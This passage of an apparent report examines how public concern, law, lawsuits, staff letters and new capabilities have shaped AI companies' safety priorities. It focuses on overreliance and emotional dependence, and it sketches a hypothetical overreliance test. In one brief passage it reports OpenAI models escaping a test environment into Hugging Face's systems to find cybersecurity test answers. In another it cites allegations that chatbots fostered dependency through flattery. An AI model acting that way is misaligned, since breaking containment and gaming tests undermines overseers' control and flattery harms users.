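The study's second question, about what would happen if nobody built the application, revealed a concern about dependence that an ordinary survey would have missed. Only 9.5% of participants named overreliance as a harm of building the application when they considered misuse, and 7% when they considered failure. But when asked what people would gain if nobody built it, 26% said that people would depend less on technology. People may find it easier to notice dependence when they imagine being free of it. The question also guarded against one-sidedness, because participants had to consider what they would lose without the application. 83% wanted their chosen application built.

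Three researchers developed the categories by reading about a quarter of the responses, and GPT-4 sorted the rest. Agreement between the model and the researchers was moderate to substantial but imperfect, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

Stories give people more room to work out how a harm would unfold. For *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) had 106 Americans write stories about the effects of personal chatbots. Participants spent an average of 45 minutes on the study. A chatbot harmed an individual in 38% of the stories and harmed society in 25%. Participants described people who lost the habit of thinking for themselves, withdrew into conversations with a chatbot or became too dependent to stop. One predicted that "the more we use AI, the more dumb we're all going to become". Another imagined the birth rate falling as isolated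 people stopped meeting one another.

All participants had first read that chatbots have limitations in accuracy, privacy and security, bias, and understanding context. Participants who raised privacy may have been repeating what they had just read. Dependence and isolation were not on that list, so these concerns are better evidence of what people think unprompted. The study appeared in January 2024, months before OpenAI began to study emotional dependence but about two years after academics had described it.

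In 44% of the stories, a chatbot improved someone's life, often by keeping a lonely or depressed person company. The stories therefore presented chatbot companionship as both a remedy for loneliness and a cause of it, a disagreement that a list of concerns alone would not have shown. Kieslich and colleagues did not try to establish which effect was more likely.

### Overreliance as a test of foresight

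Concern about overreliance is the best evidence that the public can foresee AI risks. A statement about it came first in the 2023 exercise with OpenAI, and 28 months later the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Supporters of public input could reasonably say that the company took that long to act on a public warning.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 had described the risk three months before the vote, so the vote did not alert the company to it. The participant who wrote the winning statement had probably never read the system card and may well have thought of the risk independently.

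The case for a long lead time is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI's later test covered emotional dependence on a chatbot, which the voters of 2023 had ranked near the bottom. Their top concern was closer to uncritical trust and the loss of skills. A company that followed their ranking in order would have built a test for lost skills first and might have left emotional dependence until nearly the end.

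Concern about overreliance recurs more consistently across studies. It came up among the 295 people in the Particip-AI study and in the stories about personal chatbots, and it shares a sub-category with addiction and dependency in the Reddit data. In the survey about Waso, participants raised it so often that Li and colleagues added it to their initial expert list of failures. Researchers elsewhere had been writing about overreliance for years, so its absence from one list doesn't show that experts had missed it. All these samples were American or mostly American, and the survey company Prolific recruited three of them, so the findings are less independent than the number of studies suggests.

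Researchers give more attention than developers to the risk that people will rely too much on AI and lose agency. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, overreliance and the loss of human agency made up 7% of the risks that researchers described, 2% of recorded harms and 0.6% of the risks that developers listed. The 2% is weak evidence that the public and researchers exaggerate the risk, because incident databases miss gradual harms. A person who slowly forgets how to write a clear letter will never make the news. The gap between researchers and developers is more telling, because both groups were describing what might happen.

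The public may not think overreliance is severe. Participants in the Particip-AI study rated the impact of each harm on an eight-point scale. The group of harms that includes overreliance and impeded learning averaged 4.4, compared with 6.7 for physical harm from misuse. The Delphi experts also ranked overreliance much lower for severity than they did among their personal concerns. Both groups seem to regard it as a likely but moderate harm.

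In 2023, voters therefore told OpenAI that a risk it had already described in a paragraph deserved more of its attention, rather than identifying a new one. This can be as valuable as discovering a risk, because a company with a list of fifty known risks has to decide which to measure next. But while dates can prove that the public raised a risk before experts did, showing that the public weighted a risk correctly requires an argument about what matters.

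Studies of this second kind can seem to show the public identifying risks if readers miss how the harms were chosen. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public for remedies to ten harms. Researchers had picked ten by scoring a longer list, and a policy specialist on the team then replaced three with harms that seemed more open to regulation, including overreliance. The team condensed participants' suggestions into 228 proposals. The suggestions show what people want done about overreliance, but the study can't show that they would have raised it themselves.

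### What medicine and environmental policy found

Medicine has compared experts' priorities with other people's for much longer. In *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, Tallon, Chard and Dieppe (2000) reported that drugs accounted for 59% of the research they found on treatments for osteoarthritis of the knee, and surgery for 26%. They then surveyed people this research was meant to serve. Of 67 respondents, 36% put knee replacement first and 21% chose education and advice, which researchers had largely neglected.

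Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) found a similar gap across many illnesses in *Patients', clinicians' and research communities' priorities for treatment research*. They used research priorities from partnerships organised by the James Lind Alliance, a British body that brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on research questions. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments that these partnerships wanted researchers to study, compared with 37% of those in trials without commercial sponsors and 86% of those in commercial trials.

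Every doctor already knew about exercise and physiotherapy, but patients showed that researchers were giving these treatments too little attention to serve the people who used them. The difference between the two kinds of trial also suggests that money explains much of the gap, much as commercial incentives may explain why AI companies publish so little on dependence.

Organisers of AI consultations could copy a step from the Alliance's method. Before anyone ranks the questions, the Alliance's organisers check each one against existing research and remove those already answered. AI organisers could compare each public concern with several expert lists, the research literature and companies' safety reports, then tell participants which concerns were new, which were known but unmeasured, and which already had a test. The 2023 vote might have been more informative if people had been told that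 overreliance was known but unmeasured.

Patients' authority carries over less well to AI. Someone who has had a bad knee for ten years can compare treatments from experience, and a clinician has seen hundreds of such knees. The closest equivalents are heavy users of companion chatbots and workers whose employers have introduced an AI system. But nobody has lived with an unreleased model, so the public's experience is a better guide to the next version of a familiar product than to a new kind of danger.

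Environmental policy offers a warning about following public concern too closely. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems. They judged separately how much each contributed to cancer, other illness, ecological damage and harm to things such as property and crops. The agency's spending and effort matched public opinion better than they matched its own staff's estimates of risk.

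Opinion polls showed that the public worried greatly about chemical waste dumps, which the staff generally considered a medium or low risk. The staff were much more worried than the public about radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground), indoor air pollution and global warming. Radon has no smell, no company releases it, and its victims develop lung cancer many years later. Global warming was similarly remote from everyday life in 1987, and the staff's concern about it has proved far more justified than the public's indifference.

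Like radon, AI that speeds up AI research is a risk the public almost never raises. The EPA's experience is a good reason for companies to keep testing for it. But the agency's specialists were also relying on judgement where data were thin, and a national estimate of cancer cases would not capture all the reasons for concern among people who lived beside a waste dump. They had not chosen the danger and could not easily move away.

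Later experiments tried to give lay people better information for judging risks. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) described a method and a test case, an imaginary middle school with 22 risks, including bus accidents, food poisoning, lightning and electromagnetic fields. Participants received a short sheet on each risk, with estimates of deaths and illness, the uncertainty in those estimates, and features such as how well scientists understood the danger. They ranked the risks alone, discussed them in a group and ranked them again. A companion paper tested the method on professional risk managers. Their rankings were reasonably consistent across different ways of eliciting them, and the managers agreed more with each other after the discussion.

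The experiments suggest that groups can rank unfamiliar risks in a careful and repeatable way. They did not test whether groups can find new risks, since the researchers supplied all 22. Standard sheets would help an AI assembly, but they would be much harder to fill in for AI risks. Decades of records show how often school buses crash, while nobody has comparable records for a model that escapes human control. The sheets would have to rely on uncertain estimates like those in the Delphi study. Participants might then agree closely because they had all read the same doubtful number.

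A proper test of whether the public finds AI risks that experts missed would combine methods from all of these fields. Before the public meets, specialists and companies would deposit a dated list of the risks they know about. Two panels would then work separately from different briefings. A third would get no briefing, to show how many of the other panels' concerns came from the briefings. People who did not know which panel had raised each concern would compare the concerns with the deposited list. After two or three years, the organisers would check which of the newly identified risks had led to harm, using surveys of users for slow harms and incident reports for sudden ones. None of the AI studies described here did all of this. One obstacle is that the models the panels discussed would be long out of date by the time the results arrived.

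## What has changed safety priorities so far

New capabilities and new laws have changed AI companies' safety priorities more clearly than any citizens' assembly or consultation has. Lawsuits and pressure from staff probably mattered too, but their effects are harder to prove. If a company adds a test two months after somebody sues it, the lawsuit may have caused the change, or staff may have been working on the test for a year. The evidence that something caused a change is stronger when the company gives it as the reason and had not already begun the work.

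### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework. According to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, so a bad enough result on persuasion could have blocked a release. After the revision, OpenAI relied for persuasion on its written rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into influence operations.

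OpenAI said it had re-sorted its categories to fit its five criteria, but did not say which criterion persuasion failed. Measurability is a likely candidate. A safety researcher outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Persuasion can also do good. In research at Cornell and MIT, conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

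Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake to make the change while models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said it ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies demoting risks just as their models approached them. Her concern would remain even if OpenAI's criteria were sound, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company demoted a risk on principle or for convenience.

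"Harmful manipulation" appeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* 13 months later, in May 2026. OpenAI wrote that document to show how it meets legal requirements, so its inclusion is unusually direct evidence that law caused a change.

The change was small. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks in the document, but is still developing a way to do this for manipulation. It promises not to release a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but without settled tiers for manipulation, outsiders cannot tell what would count as unacceptable. The definition names influence operations and election interference but does not mention a chatbot that manipulates one child, which was closer to Radsch's concern. Google's framework goes further by including a critical level for manipulation.

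OpenAI does not credit a public process with either decision in its documents. The British public ranked disinformation among its top three AI harms in 2023, but OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework two years later. Voters had some indirect influence on persuasion's return, since elected legislators passed the laws. Goldman and Kahn report that some Members of the European Parliament objected when a draft of the EU code made testing for disinformation voluntary.

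### Distress, emotional reliance and the lawsuits

OpenAI began to study emotional dependence in autumn 2024, well before the best-known lawsuit over a user's death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, filed that suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in August 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September and announced new routine tests on 27 October.

OpenAI's baseline tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and the company added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania. In October, it estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026, more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related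 work* (2026). If the October rates still held, about 630,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These figures are uncertain because such conversations are rare, and small differences in method can change the estimates a great deal.

More than 170 clinicians helped with the October changes by writing ideal answers, rating the models' replies and giving general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, though reviewers agreed with one another about what made a good reply only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI recruited the clinicians, and they influenced what it measured, but its announcement describes no similar role for patients or bereaved families.

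In February 2026 OpenAI said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It had already tested long conversations about self-harm. Longer simulations may also measure dependence better than the original reliance test. The company also planned to let adults name a trusted contact whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support.

By then a court had coordinated several mental health cases against OpenAI in California, and many more followed. Florida sued in June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints in two days that October, eight of them from state attorneys general. By December the California proceeding included 33 lawsuits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026).

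The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. They allege that its models encouraged dependency by flattering users and imitating human emotion. They also allege harm to critical thinking, which none of the main release rules covers. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* explains that families suing the company are still finding out whether the law can hold it responsible.

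The lawsuits may well have sped up OpenAI's research on emotional dependence, though they did not start it and the company's October announcement does not mention them. OpenAI had studied the subject for about a year without announcing a routine test, then announced one two months after the Raine family sued. But it had also withdrawn GPT-4o that August and seen how distressed some users were. The lawsuits probably affected the timing of the test more than the choice of subject. Internal documents that emerge in court may eventually settle the question.

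No assembly or panel appears to have helped change safety priorities so far. OpenAI did restore GPT-4o soon after users protested, even though those users had not organised. But clinicians later found that the new GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, so restoring GPT-4o as users asked may have prolonged the risk.

### Three governments ask for comments

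Governments can turn public concerns into rules that companies must follow, but they first have to hear those concerns. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia. They recorded who replied, how each government publicised its consultation, and whether it showed what it did with the answers.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
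|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Models that anyone can download | A plan for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published responses | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% |
| Government's reply | Interim response after five months | Report after about four months | Final plan after six days |
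| Documented effect | A temporary expert group | None | None |

About one American in a million replied to the US agency, which asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry did not attach the draft plan to its call for comments, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. Australia made the most effort, holding 11 roundtables and an online town hall that drew 345 people. Its consultation also overlapped with the official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, and this timing may have made people keener to take part.

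Aaronson and Moreno give much less detail about what people said. Anonymous American respondents strongly favoured open-source AI, and some Australian submissions asked for specialised oversight. The Australian government responded with an expert group, which operated until September 2024, to help design safeguards. Colombia's ministry said it had incorporated relevant comments, but its final plan kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes. The US report acknowledged the consultation without showing how the comments had affected it.

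All three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, which are steps on a scale of participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide. Aaronson and Moreno judged none of them "responsive" and concluded that none had really changed policy because of the comments. That seems slightly harsh on Australia, whose expert group was a modest but real result. The study relies heavily on what governments published, and an official might revise a paragraph because of a persuasive letter without saying so. The evidence therefore supports the claim that governments failed to account for their decisions better than the claim that the comments had no influence.

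The people who replied were also a poor guide to public opinion, because they chose to take part and many worked for companies, universities or campaign groups. A government could disregard 326 such responses without disregarding the public, but it would give everyone else little reason to reply next time. Across OECD member countries, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

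### Staff ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The letter warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" this work.

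The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The cautious wording attracted people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed yet, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many wanted one.

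The most obvious trigger was OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan reports that the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that Hugging Face contained the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own work. The incident made loss of control a practical problem for people whose employers had similar models.

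The letter was only partly pressure on management. Anthropic had publicly called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording.

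In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, about 10% of its staff listed on LinkedIn, compared with 3% for OpenAI and 2% for Google and DeepMind. Support was greatest at the company whose leaders had already taken a similar position. Those leaders may have made it safe to sign, or Anthropic may attract people who already worry about these risks.

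Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, just over six weeks after the letter, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him the same day. The letter was one of several possible causes. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had quit a few days earlier and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 4 September, state legislators behind three AI safety laws had urged the companies to coordinate their pace, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). OpenAI had concluded that month that Astra met its "Critical" cyber threshold.

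Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Staff signatures, even senior ones, were evidently not enough to persuade him.

Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would limit how fast AI could improve itself, but still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

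These steps gave more attention to a risk that the companies already had on their lists. They did nothing for overreliance or lost jobs.

Members of the public had supported a slowdown much earlier, as YouGov's polls of April 2023 showed. A 2025 petition gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). Executives changed their position after they became alarmed by their own models, which suggests that capabilities mattered more than public opinion. The comparison is imperfect because a ban is a much larger request than a set of tools.

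### Which causes have the best evidence?

The table compares the clearest apparent effect of each cause, including OpenAI's response to Astra described earlier.

| Cause | Clearest apparent effect | Timing | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | OpenAI restricted Astra and delayed training | Within days | Strong: OpenAI gave this reason |
| Law | Manipulation entered an OpenAI framework | 13 months after persuasion left the other one | Strong: OpenAI wrote the document to meet legal requirements |
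| Litigation | Routine tests for emotional reliance may have come sooner | Two months after the Raine lawsuit | Moderate: the research was already under way |
| Staff pressure | Executives called for a slowdown | Just over six weeks after the letter | Weak: some leaders already agreed, and other events intervened |
| Public deliberation | No clear change to a release rule or routine test | Not applicable | None found |

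Law was a strong cause of manipulation's inclusion in a framework, but its effect was small because it did not produce a threshold for manipulation. Astra's capabilities had a larger effect, leading OpenAI to change its training plans. Capabilities have this effect mainly when they trigger an existing rule.

Law and litigation are more promising for neglected risks because they can reach harms that companies have left out. A lawsuit usually needs an identifiable victim and a defendant, so it suits a death after months of conversations better than a gradual fall in wages. Legislation could cover both, but it has largely stalled in the United States. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, after midterm elections in which voters showed their unhappiness about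 AI. If it does, public opinion will have influenced companies through elections sooner than through an assembly.

Public deliberation has the weakest record and has had the fewest chances, although companies have used public input when writing rules for how their models behave. A court can order a company to pay damages and a legislature can fine it, but OpenAI promised participants in the 2023 exercise only that it would listen and respond. These cases are good evidence that advice companies are free to ignore has changed little, but we can't tell from them what an assembly would achieve if a company had to act on its findings.

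## Turning a public concern into a test, a training target or a release condition

To act on a public concern, someone first has to work out which decision would address it. If people worry about how a model behaves, its developer can train or test it differently. If they worry about how the company runs its business, the company can change its policies. Worries about jobs, concentrated power or weak regulation mostly have to be addressed by law.

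One complaint can contain several concerns. Suppose a nurse tells an assembly that AI is making her hospital unsafe. She may mean that the model gets drug doses wrong, which its developer can test. She may instead mean that the supplier hides its error rate, which calls for a company policy, or that nobody is liable when a patient is hurt, which calls for a law.

François and colleagues describe a growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec covers the model, while features such as memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies belong to the wider product. The table below sorts six concerns by the kind of response that could address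 them. The entries are illustrations.

| Concern | Training or testing the model | Company policy | Law or public spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Test whether users catch its errors | Require a human check for risky tasks | Professional rules on checking AI advice |
| Dependence on a companion chatbot | Train its replies and test months of use | Stop designing for time spent | Limits on companion products for children |
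| Not knowing that one is talking to an AI | Train the model to admit it | Label automated accounts | A duty to disclose |
| Job loss | Measure which tasks it can do | Publish data on use at work | Retraining, benefits and taxes |
| Concentrated power | Train it to refuse help with illegal power grabs | Give outsiders seats on the board | Competition law |
| Weak regulation | None | Admit outside evaluators | A regulator that can impose penalties |

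Some concerns about behaviour need a definition before anyone can test for them. In *AI + Democracy*, a talk on when to use public input, Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) gives the example of political bias. People don't agree on what counts as an unbiased answer, so Siddarth's group surveys them about definitions and sample responses. The public thus helps to write the test, although a majority's idea of a fair answer could still seem biased to a minority.

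### Weighing one risk against another

A concern that a company could act on still has to compete for staff and money. Effective altruists compare causes by their scale, how neglected they are and how easily people can make progress on them. A company could adapt the method as follows:

priority of the next unit of effort = expected harm × tractability / effort already spent

Expected harm (H) is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Tractability (T) is how well the risk responds to work on it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by past effort (E) accounts for diminishing returns, since people tend to solve the easy parts of a problem first. If the harm prevented grows with the logarithm of effort, as H × T × ln(E), one more unit of effort prevents roughly H × T / E.

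The numbers in this example are invented.

| Risk | Expected harm | Tractability | Effort already spent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, large and well studied | 100 | 1 | 90 | 1.1 |
| B, smaller and neglected | 20 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| B, if it is hard to reduce | 20 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.5 |

If both risks are equally tractable, the next unit of effort should go to B, even though A is five times as harmful. If B is very hard to reduce, the next unit should go to A. The two risks tie when B's tractability is about 0.11, so a disagreement over whether it is 0.05 or 0.15 would change where the next unit goes.

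The score ranks where the next unit of effort should go, so a first score nine times as high as A's doesn't mean B should get nine times A's budget. In the equally tractable case, B's score falls to 1.1, the same as A's, once the effort spent on B reaches 18. The company would then be spending 90 on A and 18 on B, or five times as much on the larger risk.

Public input can improve some of these numbers more than others. People who have lived with a harm can explain how bad it is, while specialists usually know more about how to reduce it. Suppose an assembly persuades staff that B's expected harm is 40 rather than 20. In the hard case, B's score would rise from 0.5 to 1.0, still just below A's. The company would still have a reason to work on A next, even though the assembly was right about the harm.

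The formula gives infinite priority to any risk nobody has worked on, because it divides by zero. It also suits work that produces results gradually. A three-year study of lost skills may produce nothing useful until its last year, so funding only a third of it could waste the money. The effort counted should include work done outside the company, since a company gains little by repeating what universities already do well.

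### How much weight should a public ranking have?

A company can use the public's ranking of concerns as evidence to correct its own estimates of harm. A more demanding proposal would have the company raise a concern's priority because the public ranked it highly, even if staff still think it minor.

One argument for turning public concerns into tests, training targets or release conditions is consent, since the public bears risks that company staff choose and has had little chance to refuse them. Using AI products is weak evidence of consent, though companies could cite it. Many people use AI because an employer expects it, and someone who likes a translation tool hasn't agreed to the development of far more powerful systems. People who never use AI can also lose a job to it. However, consent is a better argument for limits than for rankings, because when 60% of an assembly accepts a risk,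 the other 40% still hasn't agreed to it.

Another reason to listen most to people who are exposed to a harm is their local knowledge. A pharmacist knows that a colleague is unlikely to check an AI's answer at the end of a twelve-hour shift, which an engineer writing a test may not realise. A national vote would dilute the views of people like the pharmacist. But the engineer can use the pharmacist's knowledge to correct the test without giving pharmacists extra weight in the ranking.

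Public opinion may also be too unstable to set priorities. In the 2026 polls Hendrix compared that gave results by party, Democrats were more concerned about AI than Republicans, so a ranking could change with turnout even if the technology did not. Companies' lists change too. OpenAI, for example, removed persuasion from its framework. An organiser could repeat a vote every six months and act on the concerns that stay near the top.

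Risks that nobody has yet experienced are harder to handle. For example, a company that followed public rankings closely might stop testing for AI that speeds up AI research. One compromise is to let a public ranking add tests to a company's list but never remove them. The company would then keep testing for unfamiliar risks even if the public ranked them low, but every new test takes staff time from the others, so it would still need something like the formula above.

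*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, recommends using citizens' assemblies to judge what a society values and how much risk it will bear. It cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals. Assemblies are too slow to diagnose urgent technical incidents. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, while the average assembly takes 47 weeks. An assembly could therefore not have judged Astra in time, but it could have settled in advance how much cyber risk was acceptable.

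### Landemore and Tang's case for an assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (23 September 2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, give a different reason to involve the public. They argue that AI companies and governments cannot slow down alone because each fears that its rivals will race ahead. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the leading companies and national governments.

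The argument depends on whether the race is more like a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting, whatever the others do. Landemore and Tang think the race is closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay in position, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will go after the hare instead. In their comparison, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

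An example with invented numbers shows why trust between companies matters. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 4, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. The company should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that every rival will too. With five independent rivals, each 80% likely to keep its word, that chance is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the company races. If each is 90% likely to, the chance rises to 59%, and the company slows down.

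Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion, and that assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. The access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators helps with verification. But evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An independent public body might be able to reassure them.

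A weakness of this argument is that some players may prefer winning to a shared slowdown. Hendrix reports that President Trump, asked in September about calls for a slower pace, told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". For a government that believes this, the game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness would only record its defection. It is also unclear why Beijing or Washington would trust an assembly that must rely on others to inspect secret training runs.

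Landemore's earlier work has drawn a broader objection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on sortition (choosing people by lottery) and deliberation. It recommends studying lasting democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A companion post by one co-author, *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, rejects the cynical view that assemblies are only for show, because many of their supporters sincerely believe in them. It also says the profit motive helps explain why companies have put so little of the idea into practice.

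This objection has some force, since lawsuits by families and states have probably done more so far than any assembly. But organised groups represent their own members, and people with an unusual harm and no organisation would gain little if pressure were the only way to influence decisions. A lottery can at least reach some of them.

### Turning overreliance into an evaluation

Overreliance is a useful example because the public has raised it repeatedly. The test below is hypothetical, and its results are invented.

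1. Observable behaviour: choose something that a researcher can see. CIP's definition of overreliance includes accepting a model's answers uncritically, so the test measures how often people accept a wrong answer that they could have checked.
2. Task with planted errors: ask 200 adults 20 questions each about medicine leaflets. The AI suggests an answer to every question, and the leaflet is one click away. Five of the suggestions are wrong, such as a maximum dose that is twice the real one. Nobody takes any medicine, and the researchers reveal the errors afterwards.
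3. Share of errors accepted: with 200 people and five errors each, there are 1,000 chances to accept an error. If people accept 400, the share is 40%.
4. Comparison group: give another 200 people the same questions and leaflets but no AI. If they get the same five questions wrong 15% of the time, the AI has added 25 percentage points.
5. Threshold: decide before the test how large an increase is acceptable, for example 20 points.
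6. Owner: name a manager who must fix the problem or delay the release, and who must publish the result.

The researchers should also count how often people reject correct suggestions. Otherwise a model could pass because its users distrusted everything it said. Testing versions with and without expressions of doubt would also be worthwhile, because such expressions can increase trust, as OpenAI warned in 2023.

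If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points in both groups, the margin of error on the 25-point increase is about 6 points. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 31 points, so it could fall on either side of the 20-point threshold. The company therefore needs a rule for uncertain results. It could require the whole range to be below 20, much as OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out a critical cyber capability.

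A threshold based only on the share of errors users accept could block the safer of two models, because it ignores accuracy. Suppose an old model gets 10% of its answers wrong and users accept 30% of those errors. It then misleads users with 3 in every 100 answers. If a new model gets 2% wrong and users accept 80% of those errors, it misleads them with 1.6 in every 100. Users are far less critical of the new model, but it misleads them about half as often.

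However, a user who has stopped checking may also be losing the ability to check, which is closer to what the 2023 voters feared. Measuring that loss takes a longer study, in which researchers could randomly assign people to work with or without the AI for three months, then test both groups without it. Companies could not repeat this study before every release, but they could run it once a year and use the short test in between.

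Members of the public are well placed to help with the second and fifth steps. They can suggest settings where a missed error would hurt someone, and an assembly could debate how many extra mistakes are tolerable. The researchers would also have to recruit people who differ in their ability to check an answer. A blind person who asks what a photograph shows, for example, may have no linked leaflet to check the answer against.

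### Training a model on public principles

Developers can also train a model to behave as the public wants. Anthropic and CIP tried this in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment. The experiment built on Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, then judges which of two answers fits them better. Those judgements become the feedback for further training.

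In the public version, about 1,000 Americans supplied the principles through Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike. It can score a statement by multiplying together the shares of each group that agree with it, which rewards agreement across groups. For example, if 90% of one group and 40% of another agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If 65% of each group agrees, the score is 0.42, although the average support is the same.

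The researchers turned the statements into a constitution, trained a model on it and compared that model with one trained on the company's own principles. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the company's model might refuse to answer.

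Huang and colleagues showed that a developer can train a model on public principles without a measured loss of ability. However, a better bias score is only one outcome, and the exercise covered only how a model should behave. Anthropic reported in its March 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights drawn from this research. This is an encouraging exception, because concerns about harms to disabled people tend to lose public votes, but a general principle about respect would not stop a model from giving a blind cook dangerous advice.

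### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

OpenAI tried a different approach in 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the exercise, which followed smaller pilot studies with around 1,000 people, mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset* lists 1,012 people, 1,078 prompts and 18,384 evaluations, which is about 18 evaluations per person and 17 per prompt.

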